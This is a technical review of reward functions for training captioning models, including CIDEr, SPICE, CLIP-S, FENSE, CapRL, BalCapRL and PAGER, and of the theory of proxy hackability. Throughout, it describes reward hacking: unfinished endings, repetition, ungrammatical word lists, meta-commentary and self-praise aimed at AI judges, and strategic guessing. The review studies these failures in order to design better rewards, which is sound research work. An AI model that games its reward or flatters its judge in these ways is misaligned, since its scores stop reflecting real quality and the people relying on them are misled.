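| Share similar to a human description | 0.65 | 0.97 |

CIDEr and SPICE have similar correlations with human ratings of correctness. Their correlations with ratings of detail differ much more, although neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The human captions may also have strongly influenced the result, since there were only 16 systems. SPICE ranked them first, as the judges did, and CIDEr ranked them seventh. But SPICE was also the only metric to pick out the five best competition entries.

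A reward has to score single captions, and at that level SPICE's lead over CIDEr nearly disappears. On Flickr8K, a smaller photo dataset with expert ratings, Anderson and colleagues measured a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr, against 0.73 between human judges. Ignoring ties, 0.45 means the metric orders about 72% of caption pairs as people do and gets the rest wrong. Averaging scores over a thousand images hides many of these errors. Training also averages over many captions, so random errors do little harm, but errors that always favour the same kind of caption add up.

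### Which captions the tests contained

The Flickr8K test could not show whether a metric tolerates bad grammar. Kilickaya and colleagues point out that its captions were all grammatical because a retrieval system had picked them from existing ones. SPICE ignores grammar, but such a test does not penalize it for that. Kilickaya and colleagues also found that SPICE was very good at identifying irrelevant captions but did not separate bad captions well from somewhat better ones.

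The same gap applies to unfinished endings. Guo and colleagues' models produced none before SCST, so human ratings of those earlier captions could not have shown that CIDEr rewards captions ending in "with a".

The ratings by Kasai and colleagues show how much a correlation can depend on the captions in the test. Of the five sets of captions, one human and four from models, the human set came first with the raters, mainly because it covered more of what mattered in the images, but fourth on both CIDEr and SPICE. The published averages give these correlations with the total human rating:

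| Metric | Four models only | Four models and human captions |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| SPICE | 0.99 | 0.46 |

Four or five data points are too few to judge either metric in general. But adding one source of a different kind reduced CIDEr's correlation with human ratings from almost perfect to almost zero. SPICE ranked human captions first in 2015 but not in the evaluation by Kasai and colleagues. The reason is unclear, because the models had improved and the evaluation also used four references per image instead of forty.

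Researchers also adapt rating schemes to the captions they have. Kasai and colleagues first scored fluency from 1 to 5, like precision and recall. After finding that nearly all the captions were fluent, they switched to small deductions of 0.1 points for an error that software could easily correct and 0.5 or more for a broken sentence. The average deduction was 0.01. This scheme makes sense for ranking these models, but it would be a mild penalty for a model that left half its captions unfinished.

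Newer metrics go through much the same tests. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) checks its metric against human ratings on four datasets, including PASCAL-50S, Flickr8K and the ratings by Kasai and colleagues. All four datasets are older than the metric, so none can contain captions from a model trained to raise its score.

### From correlation to optimisation

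A small invented example shows how a metric can agree with people almost perfectly and still be a bad reward. Suppose a model produces three kinds of caption:

- Good captions, which people and the metric both rate 4, make up 49.95% of its output.
- Poor captions, which people and the metric both rate 2, make up another 49.95%.
- Odd captions, which people rate 1 and the metric rates 5, make up the remaining 0.1%.

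The metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.99. Someone who rated 100 captions would have a 90% chance of seeing no odd ones.

Suppose training multiplies each caption's probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the exact solution when training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO. A weaker penalty means a larger k.

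| k | Odd captions (%) | Average metric score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.98 | 3.92 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 45 | 4.45 | 2.66 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 98 | 4.98 | 1.07 | −1.00 |

At first, training replaces poor captions with good ones, and both the metric score and the human ratings rise. Once the poor captions are gone, the only way to raise the score further is to produce more odd captions. The correlation between score and rating then falls from 0.99 to −1.00, even though each caption's score has not changed.

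Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. They also prove a limit on how bad it can get. If r is the correlation on the starting model's output, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward there, then

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far training has moved the model. It equals the average ratio of a caption's new probability to its old one, minus 1, where the average is over captions sampled from the trained model.

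In the example, χ² is 1.08 at k = 2, and the formula guarantees that the human rating rises by at least 0.85 points. The actual rise is 0.92. At k = 6, χ² is 199, and the formula allows a fall of up to 0.34 points. The rating falls by almost exactly that much. A high correlation therefore offers some protection, but only while the model stays close to where it started.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings outside captioning. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but unrestrained training left the true reward lower than at the start.

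In one setting, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a learned reward and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the usual penalty and to 16.9 with one based on χ², which grows faster for outputs that were very unlikely under the starting model. SCST uses neither penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided training on the larger reward model because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

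### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their main theorem is that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

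A metric can rank every caption correctly and still fail this condition. Suppose captions A, B and C have true values of 5, 3 and 1, and the metric scores them 5, 4 and 1. A model that always writes B has a true value of 3 and a metric score of 4. A model that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 3.4 on both. The metric scores the first model higher, but the second is better. To rank the models correctly, the metric would also have to get the relative sizes of the differences between captions right.

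Limiting the policies helps only in some cases. The theorem still holds for policies that score close to the maximum, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a reward is unhackable only if the things it leaves out do not together matter more than any one thing it includes. SPICE leaves out grammar, which surely matters more to a reader than one additional matching object.

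Captioning meets most of the theorem's conditions. At each step, the situation is the image and the words so far, and the choice is the next word. The reward depends only on the finished caption. A limited vocabulary and a maximum length keep the numbers of situations and choices finite, as the theorem requires.

The theorem applies only to sets of policies in which the word probabilities in every situation can vary independently, at least slightly. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible partial captions, so it cannot vary all these probabilities independently. Skalse and colleagues show that for infinite sets that do not meet this condition, unhackable proxies are sometimes possible and sometimes not. The theorem therefore does not prove that every imperfect metric is hackable for a given captioning model.

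Two models are enough to show that CIDEr is hackable. Ordinary SCST scored higher on CIDEr than the model with Guo and colleagues' four-word constraint, but their volunteers preferred the constrained model's captions. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Their definition includes cases where a good policy has a low proxy score, but these matter less because training is unlikely to find such a policy.

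### A direct test with human raters

The best way to test a reward is to train on it and have people judge the result, as Liu and colleagues did with their SPIDEr model and the one trained on a mixture of four metrics. Three raters judged each caption for 492 images as "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent". Liu and colleagues used the majority rating and left out images without one.

Both rewards improved on the 38% of captions rated "not bad" ("okay" or better) after cross-entropy training, though both models stayed far below the 87% for human captions. The SPIDEr model's lead of 4 percentage points over the mixture model was statistically significant (p = 0.014). COCO's own metrics put the two in the opposite order:

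| Trained on | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| Mixture of four metrics | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

Someone choosing between the two models by any of these four scores would have picked the one that people liked less.

Liu and colleagues credit SPIDEr's success to its combination of meaning and fluency, but their experiment cannot confirm that. Compared with the mixture, SPIDEr adds SPICE and drops BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, and either change could have helped. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on CIDEr alone but reported no human ratings for it, so the contribution of SPICE remains unknown.

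The raters may also not have judged fluency strictly. Liu and colleagues write that they told raters to consider it, but their published definitions of the four grades cover only correctness, completeness and specificity. A caption is "bad" if it misses the main content or contains obvious inventions. A correct caption that ended in "with a" could still be "good" by those definitions.

The training may not have pushed the rewards very far, either. The model trained on CIDEr alone reached a CIDEr-D score of 99.5, lower than both models in the table trained on a combination of metrics. A fully optimised CIDEr model should have had the highest CIDEr score. The results may therefore correspond to the early stage in the invented example, where the score and the ratings still rise together.

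### What adding metrics together achieves

SPIDEr weights CIDEr-D and SPICE equally, but CIDEr-D has more influence on the score because it runs from 0 to 10, while SPICE runs from 0 to 1. Labbé and colleagues note that the average therefore runs from 0 to 5.5. In their earlier four-metric mixture, Liu and colleagues had chosen weights that brought the metrics to a similar size, multiplying METEOR by 5 and ROUGE by 2. For SPIDEr, they chose equal weights after initial experiments.

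In training, each metric's influence depends on how much it varies from caption to caption. There are no published figures for this variation in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the four models that Kasai and colleagues rated give some idea. The models' average CIDEr scores ranged from 1.11 to 1.42 and their SPICE scores from 0.21 to 0.26. If the two metrics are added together, CIDEr accounts for 85% of the difference between the best and worst models.

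Labbé and colleagues show how abruptly SPIDEr can change when one word does. They worked on audio captioning, which uses the same metrics to evaluate descriptions of sound recordings. For a recording of a person speaking and a goat bleating, their model proposed these captions among others:

| Caption | SPIDEr |
|---|---|
| "a woman speaks and a sheep bleats" | 0.190 |
| "a man speaks and a sheep bleats" | 0.344 |
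| "a woman speaks and a goat bleats" | 1.259 |

Four of the five references mention a man and none mentions a woman, but the caption that mentions a goat and a woman scores far higher than the others. Changing "sheep" to "goat" raises the score by 1.07. SPICE can contribute at most 0.5 to the average, so more than half of the increase must come from CIDEr-D.

Adding SPICE does little to correct CIDEr's faults because CIDEr dominates the combined reward. In Guo and colleagues' simpler model, removing the fragments lowered the average CIDEr score by 5.7 points. Since 46.4% of the captions had fragments, the fragments raised those captions' scores by an average of about 12 points, or 0.12 on the original scale. In the earlier example with a typical SPICE score of 0.20, an unmatched tuple lowered the score by only 0.005. Even if the parser treated "with a" as a wrong relation, SPICE would therefore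 need about 25 times the weight of CIDEr to cancel the gain. This is a second likely reason why adding SPICE to the reward did not fix the unfinished endings in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Such a large weight would bring back the rambling captions. For the photograph of the woman in a red coat, the 30-word caption scored 0.075 higher on SPICE than its first eight words alone. Multiplied by 25, that difference becomes 1.9, which is more than the entire CIDEr score of a typical caption, and CIDEr-D's length penalty could not outweigh it.

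With equal weights, the combination of CIDEr-D and SPICE works better against SPICE's faults, because CIDEr-D heavily penalises the long strings of repeated phrases that SPICE does not. A weighted sum can discourage a fault only if one metric penalises it by more than the other rewards it, so no choice of weights will help if neither metric penalises the fault.

Combining metrics also improves agreement with human ratings only slightly. Kilickaya and colleagues rescaled several metrics to run from 0 to 1 and tried every combination. The best combined SPICE, METEOR and Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far apart the words of two sentences are in meaning. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 on Flickr8K, compared with 0.64 for SPICE alone, and 0.45 on a second dataset, compared with 0.44 for METEOR alone. They chose the combination for its results on these same datasets,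 so even these small gains may be overestimates.

### Penalties for bad grammar

A different remedy is to add a direct check on the sentence itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, developed one for audio captioning, where unfinished and repetitive captions were common. They showed the need for it with a recording whose reference is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background":

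| Caption | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise" | 0.11 | 0 |
| "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| The same with "and in the" at the end | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The first caption is the only accurate one, and it has the lowest score on both metrics. The three meaningless words raise CIDEr by more than half and leave SPICE unchanged.

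To catch such endings, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to detect errors in captions. They created its training examples by damaging human captions in five ways, which included adding "and a" at the end, repeating an event and deleting a verb. Their metric, FENSE, measures similarity in meaning with another language model, Sentence-BERT, and divides a caption's score by 10 if the detector puts the probability of an error above 90%. SPIDEr-FL applies the same penalty to SPIDEr.

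They tested the penalty on pairs of captions for which four people had chosen the better one. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people on two audio datasets:

| Metric | AudioCaps, without → with penalty (%) | Clotho, without → with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 62.4 → 75.3 | 59.0 → 68.2 |
| SPICE | 59.7 → 62.8 | 56.3 → 62.1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 79.6 → 85.3 | 71.8 → 75.7 |

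On AudioCaps, the penalty raised Sentence-BERT's agreement with people from 73.6% to 84.6% on pairs of model captions, but changed it by less than one point on pairs that included a human caption. Without the penalty, CIDEr agreed with people on 61.2% of the pairs of model captions and SPICE on 49.1%, which is no better than guessing. One of the four systems that wrote these captions had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the captions were closer than those in the usual tests to the ones a reward would score. However, Zhou and colleagues did not report that system's results separately. SPICE may also do badly because it looks for visual attributes and relations that captions of sounds seldom mention.

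The penalty is large enough to matter in a reward. A fragment that adds 0.12 to CIDEr adds 0.06 to the SPIDEr average. If the caption's SPIDEr score is 0.6, detection lowers it by about 0.6, ten times what the fragment added. Adding fragments would therefore reduce a model's average reward unless the detector missed more than 90% of them.

On 723 model captions that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, the detector found 76.4% of the faulty ones, and 96.8% of the captions it flagged were faulty. Because it was trained on five kinds of artificial damage, it probably misses some kinds of error nearly every time. Training a captioning model with this reward would favour those errors, whereas random misses at the same rate would be acceptable. Zhou and colleagues used FENSE only for evaluation, so their results do not show how well it would work as a reward. The penalty also does nothing about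 false captions, such as the fluent one about the wind.

Later metrics have kept the idea. *MACE* (2024) adds a comparison with the recording itself and keeps an all-or-nothing fluency penalty. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process sound and video together, uses a graded version of FENSE:

score = (1 − 0.9 D) × similarity

where D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the caption contains an error. The graded version would probably be harder to exploit in training. With Zhou and colleagues' threshold, a caption with a D of 0.89 keeps its full score, so a model could gain by making its errors just inconspicuous enough. With the graded penalty, the same caption loses 80% of its score.

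## Rewards that look at the image, and rewards with several parts

Unlike CIDEr and SPICE, a score that compares the caption with the image itself could reward true details that no annotator mentioned. CLIP, the retrieval model behind some measures of distinctiveness, provides such a score. It has one encoder for images and one for text, which turn a matching image and text into vectors that point in similar directions. The score, CLIP-S, is

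CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, caption vector), 0)

### What CLIP-S rewards and what it ignores

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used a version of SCST to train the same captioning model on several rewards. To measure detail, they took 1,000 images and had five people per image write phrases for the background, the objects and the relations between them. The last three columns give the percentage of those words that the captions contain.

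| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

Training on CLIP-S doubled R@1 compared with training on CIDEr, and raised it well above the 29.5 that human captions reached. The retrieval model was also a CLIP model, so part of this gain may only mean that the captions suit CLIP. The word lists are better evidence because people wrote them. On these lists, the largest improvement over CIDEr was in the background, which short captions tend to skip.

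The sentences, however, became ungrammatical. For a photograph of planes at an airport, the model added fog, which no reference mentions, and ended the caption with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP learned to match text with images, and a list of relevant words can match an image about as well as a sentence can. Like SPICE, CLIP-S therefore doesn't penalize bad grammar.

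Cho and colleagues' remedy resembles the error detector that Zhou and colleagues built for audio captions. Cho and colleagues damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on CLIP's text vectors to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The new reward is 2 × CLIP-S + g. In their evaluation, CLIP-S averaged 0.860 without the grammar term and 0.793 with it. The reward doubles this difference to 0.134, so broken grammar would earn a higher total reward only if it lowered g by less than about that much. This estimate is rough because they also fine-tuned the text encoder for the new reward. With the new reward, the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

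Adding CIDEr instead of the grammar term also kept the captions conventional, but it removed most of the extra detail. CIDEr probably dominated the combined reward, as it does in SPIDEr.

Ten people compared captions for 50 images. Overall, they preferred captions from the model with the grammar term in 51.0% of judgements and captions from the CIDEr-trained model in 30.8%, with the rest ties. The margin was narrower against the model trained only with cross-entropy, at 49.0% to 41.8%. They also compared the captions on background, objects, attributes and relations, but no question was specifically about grammar.

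### Staying close to the original model

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, repeated the experiment with CLIP-S and with PAC-S, a newer score of the same kind. They compared SCST with their own method, DiCO, which has no grammar term. These are the results with their largest image encoder, and an automatic classifier supplied the last column:

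| Reward and method | CLIP-S | PAC-S | CIDEr | Grammatical captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S, SCST | 0.865 | 0.834 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| CLIP-S, DiCO | 0.837 | 0.856 | 82.6 | 95.4 |
| PAC-S, SCST | 0.805 | 0.862 | 51.1 | 72.6 |
| PAC-S, DiCO | 0.812 | 0.877 | 89.1 | 94.3 |

One SCST caption begins "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors". A CIDEr score of 1.1 probably overstates the loss of content, because CIDEr-D penalizes long strings severely. METEOR only fell to 23.0, compared with 27.1 for DiCO, so the captions still contained many of the right words.

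The two rewards seem to have failed for different reasons. On CLIP-S, the ungrammatical captions scored higher than DiCO's fluent ones, which is reward hacking. On PAC-S, DiCO's captions were more fluent and also scored higher, so the failure there came from the training method, SCST, which missed these better captions.

DiCO does without reinforcement learning. The model generates five captions per image, and the metric picks the best one, w, leaving four losers, lᵢ. Let ρ be a caption's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

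L = −log σ(β [log ρ(w) − Σᵢ γᵢ log ρ(lᵢ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.2. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the losers furthest behind. With the published settings, if there were only two losers, 0.01 and 0.02 points behind the winner, they would get weights of 5% and 95%.

At the start every ρ is 1, so the bracket is 0. As training makes the winner more probable relative to the losers, the bracket grows and the push weakens in proportion to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 when the bracket reaches 20. SCST has no mechanism that weakens the push in this way. Moratelli and colleagues derive their loss from the same objective as the exponential formula in the earlier invented example, with k equal to 1/β.

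They also had people compare captions for 1,000 images, counting a tie as half a preference for each side. The table shows how often people preferred the other model's caption to DiCO's (trained on PAC-S):

| Other model | More helpful to someone who cannot see the image (%) | More correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP-S | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP-S and grammar | 41.3 | 36.7 |
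| SCST on PAC-S | 44.6 | 40.6 |

People clearly rejected the captions from CLIP-S alone, but only modestly preferred DiCO to SCST on PAC-S. GPT-3.5, which saw the reference captions but not the images, barely distinguished those two, choosing SCST 48.5% of the time.

### Questions and judges

For the longer captions of current models, the reward usually comes from another model that reads the caption. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) score a caption by how well a language model that cannot see the image can use it to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of questions answered correctly. They chose this design because captioning models trained with rewards from AI judges had exploited the judges' biases towards long or short text.

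A larger vision-language model writes the questions. A small one then keeps only those it answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions answerable from common knowledge. It also removes questions about details too fine for the small model to see, so the reward never tests those details.

The reward has no term for length, and a false statement lowers it only if it makes the answering model get a question wrong. If each question has four options, the model is right about a quarter of the time without help from the caption, so stating a guess raises the expected reward if the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. If no question covers the subject, the guess has no effect on the reward. The incentive is much like that of SPICE, where a one-in-ten chance could be enough, except that SPICE lowers the score slightly for every wrong tuple.

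*BalCapRL* includes the resulting model's caption for a photograph of a bird on a statue. A human description mentions a stone hand reaching towards the bird, but in the model's caption the hand wears gloves, "likely belonging to a gardener or someone working in the area".

Lu and colleagues object that question-based rewards leave such inventions unpunished, and propose VCap, in which a judge sees the image, a reference description and the new caption. The judge looks for facts that the caption omits and for contradictions between the two texts, then checks each one against the image. If the image contradicts the reference, the image prevails. The judge gives scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is

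0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

Lu and colleagues analyse an idealised version. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference states m of them, chosen at random, and the caption states c of the N correctly. The probability that the caption covers the whole reference is

c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with m factors

With N = 20 and m = 5, this probability is 1.6% for 10 correct facts, 19% for 15 and 100% for all 20. The judge catches a false claim only if it concerns something the reference describes, so it misses a single error 15/20 = 75% of the time and misses both of two errors 15/20 × 14/19 = 55% of the time. However short the reference, the best caption states every fact and makes no errors, whereas CIDEr scores a caption by how closely it resembles the references.

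The weak point is the assumption of randomness. In the first round of training, the references came from the same model as it was before reinforcement learning. That model presumably names the same conspicuous things each time and overlooks the same small ones, so errors about the small ones could repeatedly go undetected. The second round has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its references came from the model trained in the first.

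An ablation suggests that most of the benefit of training with this judge comes from comparing the caption with the reference text, even when the judge also has the image. On CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions, the model averaged 77.9 before training and 81.5 after the first round. When the judge had only the image and the caption, the trained model scored 77.7. When it had only the caption and the reference, the model scored 81.0. On a second benchmark, DecapBench, removing the image lowered the score by 1.7 points, and removing the reference lowered it by 3.8.

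### Writing too much, too little or nothing checkable

*BalCapRL* gives the most direct evidence of what models do when part of a reward is missing. Its judge splits a caption into small assertions and computes three rewards. Precision is the share of assertions that are true and "pointable", meaning a person could point to the thing in the image. Recall is the share of a reference description that the caption covers. A language score rates clarity, fluency and coherence, and it drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

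The table shows how a small vision-language model performed when training left out one part at a time. DCScore measures a caption's correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption supports question answering, and in CapArena an AI judge picks the better of two captions.

| Reward | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 1.0 |
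| All parts | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 1.5 |
| Without the language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 2.9 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 1.2 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 1.2 |
| Without the pointability test | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 1.8 |
| Without length limits | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 0.6 |

Without the language score, the captions nearly tripled in length. They got the best scores in the table on DCScore and CaptionQA but fell far in CapArena. The CapRL model shows the same pattern in *BalCapRL*'s tests, where its captions are three times as long as at the start and it scores 82.6 on CaptionQA and −50.6 in CapArena. This is a large improvement if measured only by question answering, and perhaps also for producing data to train other models.

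Leaving out precision had the opposite effect. DCScore fell by more than ten points, but the CapArena score hardly changed, so the AI judge's comparisons apparently depend little on whether the captions are true.

The pointability test counters an exploit that *BalCapRL* calls meta-commentary. Without the test, the model described a photograph of three stone blocks as "a testament to the power of appreciation for the natural world". A judge can hardly call such a remark false. If 6 of a caption's 10 assertions are true, precision is 0.6, and adding ten remarks that the judge accepts raises it to 16/20 = 0.8. With the test, those remarks no longer count as true, so adding them lowers precision to 6/20 = 0.3. SPICE-trained models padded their captions with repetition because SPICE barely penalized it, whereas meta-commentary increased the reward when there was no pointability test.

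Captions need both a minimum and a maximum length. Precision also rises when a model drops every claim it is unsure of, much as a model can get a perfect CHAIR score by naming no objects. Without limits, captions shrank to 0.6 times their original length, and an upper limit alone did not help. With a lower limit as well, caption length increased with the upper limit. Captions were 0.9 times their original length when the upper limit was the reference's length, 1.5 times when it was twice the reference's length, and 2.4 times when it was three times the reference's length.

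These limits differ from CIDEr-D's length penalty, which raises the score for each word that brings a caption closer to the reference's length. Within the limits, an extra word doesn't raise the reward by itself, so a model has less reason to add "with a". But the limits also don't discourage a model from writing captions just short of the upper limit.

Unlike word-counting metrics, judges that read language can also be exploited by captions that include self-praise, such as "all elements have been described". Lu and colleagues tell their judge to lower the text quality score for such remarks, but that score has so little weight that one more point for completeness makes up for four lost points of text quality.

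In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu and colleagues examine where in a caption padding and errors occur. They took six models' captions of 198 images, split each caption into quarters, and compared each sentence with claims from a detailed human description. They counted a sentence as generic if it neither matched nor contradicted any claim, although some such sentences may be true details that the human left out. On average, the share of contradicted sentences was 10 percentage points higher in the middle half than in the first quarter. The share of generic sentences rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last, where captions turned to remarks about atmosphere.

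Their reward, PAGER, has four terms:

- Coverage adds points for claims that the caption supports and subtracts points for those it contradicts.
- A middle term gives extra credit for correct fine details in the second and third quarters, where models tend to invent them.
- A tail term subtracts points for generic sentences in the last quarter.
- A length term subtracts points beyond a budget that grows with the number of claims, because otherwise a model could raise its coverage by writing more.

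Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which a single weight increases towards the end of the caption. The table gives percentages of sentences, some of them worked out from the published differences:

| Model | Contradicted, first quarter | Contradicted, middle half | Contradicted, last quarter | Generic, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 42.2 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
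| CapRL | 25.5 | 38.0 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| PAGER | 31.8 | 35.4 | 23.5 | 32.9 |
| Single increasing weight | 32.2 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |

The single weight produced the fewest generic endings but more false ones than PAGER did, because it rewarded detail late in the caption without enough control on whether that detail was true.

The main measure Hu and colleagues use overstates PAGER's advantage over CapRL. They measure mid-caption hallucination as the rise in error rate from the first quarter of a caption to its middle half, which is 3.6 points for PAGER and 12.5 for CapRL. Most of that gap comes from CapRL's captions having fewer errors at the start. Averaged over the four quarters, the error rates are close, at 31.5% for PAGER and 32.5% for CapRL.

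Because the middle term depends on where a detail appears, a model could also earn the bonus by moving a correct detail from the opening to the middle, without describing anything new. Hu and colleagues do not report this exploit.

### Adding the parts together

Because ordinary GRPO adds the parts of a reward before normalising, it cannot distinguish captions with equal totals. *BalCapRL* instead normalises each part separately and then adds the results, following a method called GDPO. Here is an invented group of four captions, with precision and recall weighted equally:

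| Caption | Precision | Recall | Total | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0 | +0.97 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.97 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.55 | +1.41 | +1.34 |

Caption A is accurate but brief, while caption B covers more and makes more mistakes. Their totals are equal, and ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of zero, so it learns nothing from either. But precision varies less in this group than recall, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.22. A's precision is 1.41 standard deviations above average and its recall is only 0.45 below, so normalizing the two separately gives A a combined score of +0.97.

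Normalising each part separately still leaves ties. Within a group, it has the same effect as dividing each part's weight by that part's standard deviation, so different pairs of captions tie instead. It does prevent a part with a large spread from dominating the total, as CIDEr dominates SPIDEr. But trivial differences in any one part can then count as much as large ones, as they already do for the total in ordinary GRPO.

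In *BalCapRL*'s experiment, adding the parts first lowered DCScore to 38.0, CaptionQA to 67.0 and CapArena to −71.8, all worse than before reinforcement learning. *BalCapRL* attributes this to the loss of fine distinctions between captions. Since the two methods of combining the parts also give them different effective weights, a sum with better weights might have done less damage. *BalCapRL* also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. Dropping it made training more stable, but the reward itself then has to prevent the kind of collapse that DiCO prevents by staying close to the original model.

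Kim, Shin and Lim (2026), in *Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning*, use the same normalisation for captions of medical images. They combine four rewards in the ratio 4:4:1:1:

- similarity in meaning to the reference caption, from a biomedical language model
- overlap of words and nearby word pairs with the reference
- a comparison of which images in a large collection the caption and the reference each fit best
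- agreement between the clinical findings in the two texts and the relations between them

The last reward resembles SPICE but fixes two of its weaknesses. Each finding is labeled as present or absent, and the labels must match, so "pleural effusion" earns no credit if the reference has "no pleural effusion". Each finding in the reference can also match only one finding in the caption. If both texts contain the same two findings, the entity score is 4/4 = 1. If the caption then repeats one of them in other words, the score drops to 4/5 = 0.8. Under SPICE, rewording a relation gave the caption a second chance to match. Kim and colleagues designed these rules to prevent wrong or repeated findings from earning credit, but they do not describe a model that learned to exploit a simpler version.

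All these rewards are sums, so a large gain in one part can pay for a loss in another. *RefCaptioner* (2026) multiplies instead. Its task is to describe a video and tag each phrase with the matching picture from a set that includes irrelevant ones. Tagging every picture would maximise coverage, and tagging none would avoid all errors. The reward is roughly

coverage × (1 − λ × error rate)

With λ = 1, the reward stays at 0.4 if coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the error rate rises from 0 to 0.5. A caption that covers nothing scores zero, even if it contains no errors.

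### Which results people checked

Most of the reported gains come from tests that use other AI models. In Xing and colleagues' main test of caption quality, a language model answers questions from the captions, much as in the training reward. On this test, CapRL improved on its starting model by 8.4 percentage points and roughly matched a model with 24 times as many parameters. A more independent test used a million of CapRL's captions to train other models. In one setting, those models beat ones trained on an existing caption dataset by 6.8 points on questions about infographics and 3.6 on questions about charts. This is good evidence that the captions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that people would want to read them.

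*BalCapRL*'s benchmark scores also come from AI judges. With adjusted weights, its 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 on DCScore, 75.0 on CaptionQA and −3.8 in CapArena, all better than before training. The link to human opinion is indirect. A metric that combines the three rewards ranks existing captioning models almost as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.956. But CIDEr and SPICE had also matched human judgments well in similar tests before anyone trained on them, and this ranking does not include *BalCapRL*'s own models.

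For PAGER, Hu and colleagues compared the judge used in training with human labels on 347 claims and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). This supports the judge's assessments of the text, but training still uses a reference description in place of the image. In CapArena comparisons on a set of 400 images, PAGER won 89 times against CapRL and lost 8 times. If the comparison covered every image, about three quarters of the results were ties. CapRL scored higher on DCScore, 55.2 to 52.6. Hu and colleagues also collected human preferences from unpaid volunteers they knew, and treat those preferences only as descriptive evidence.

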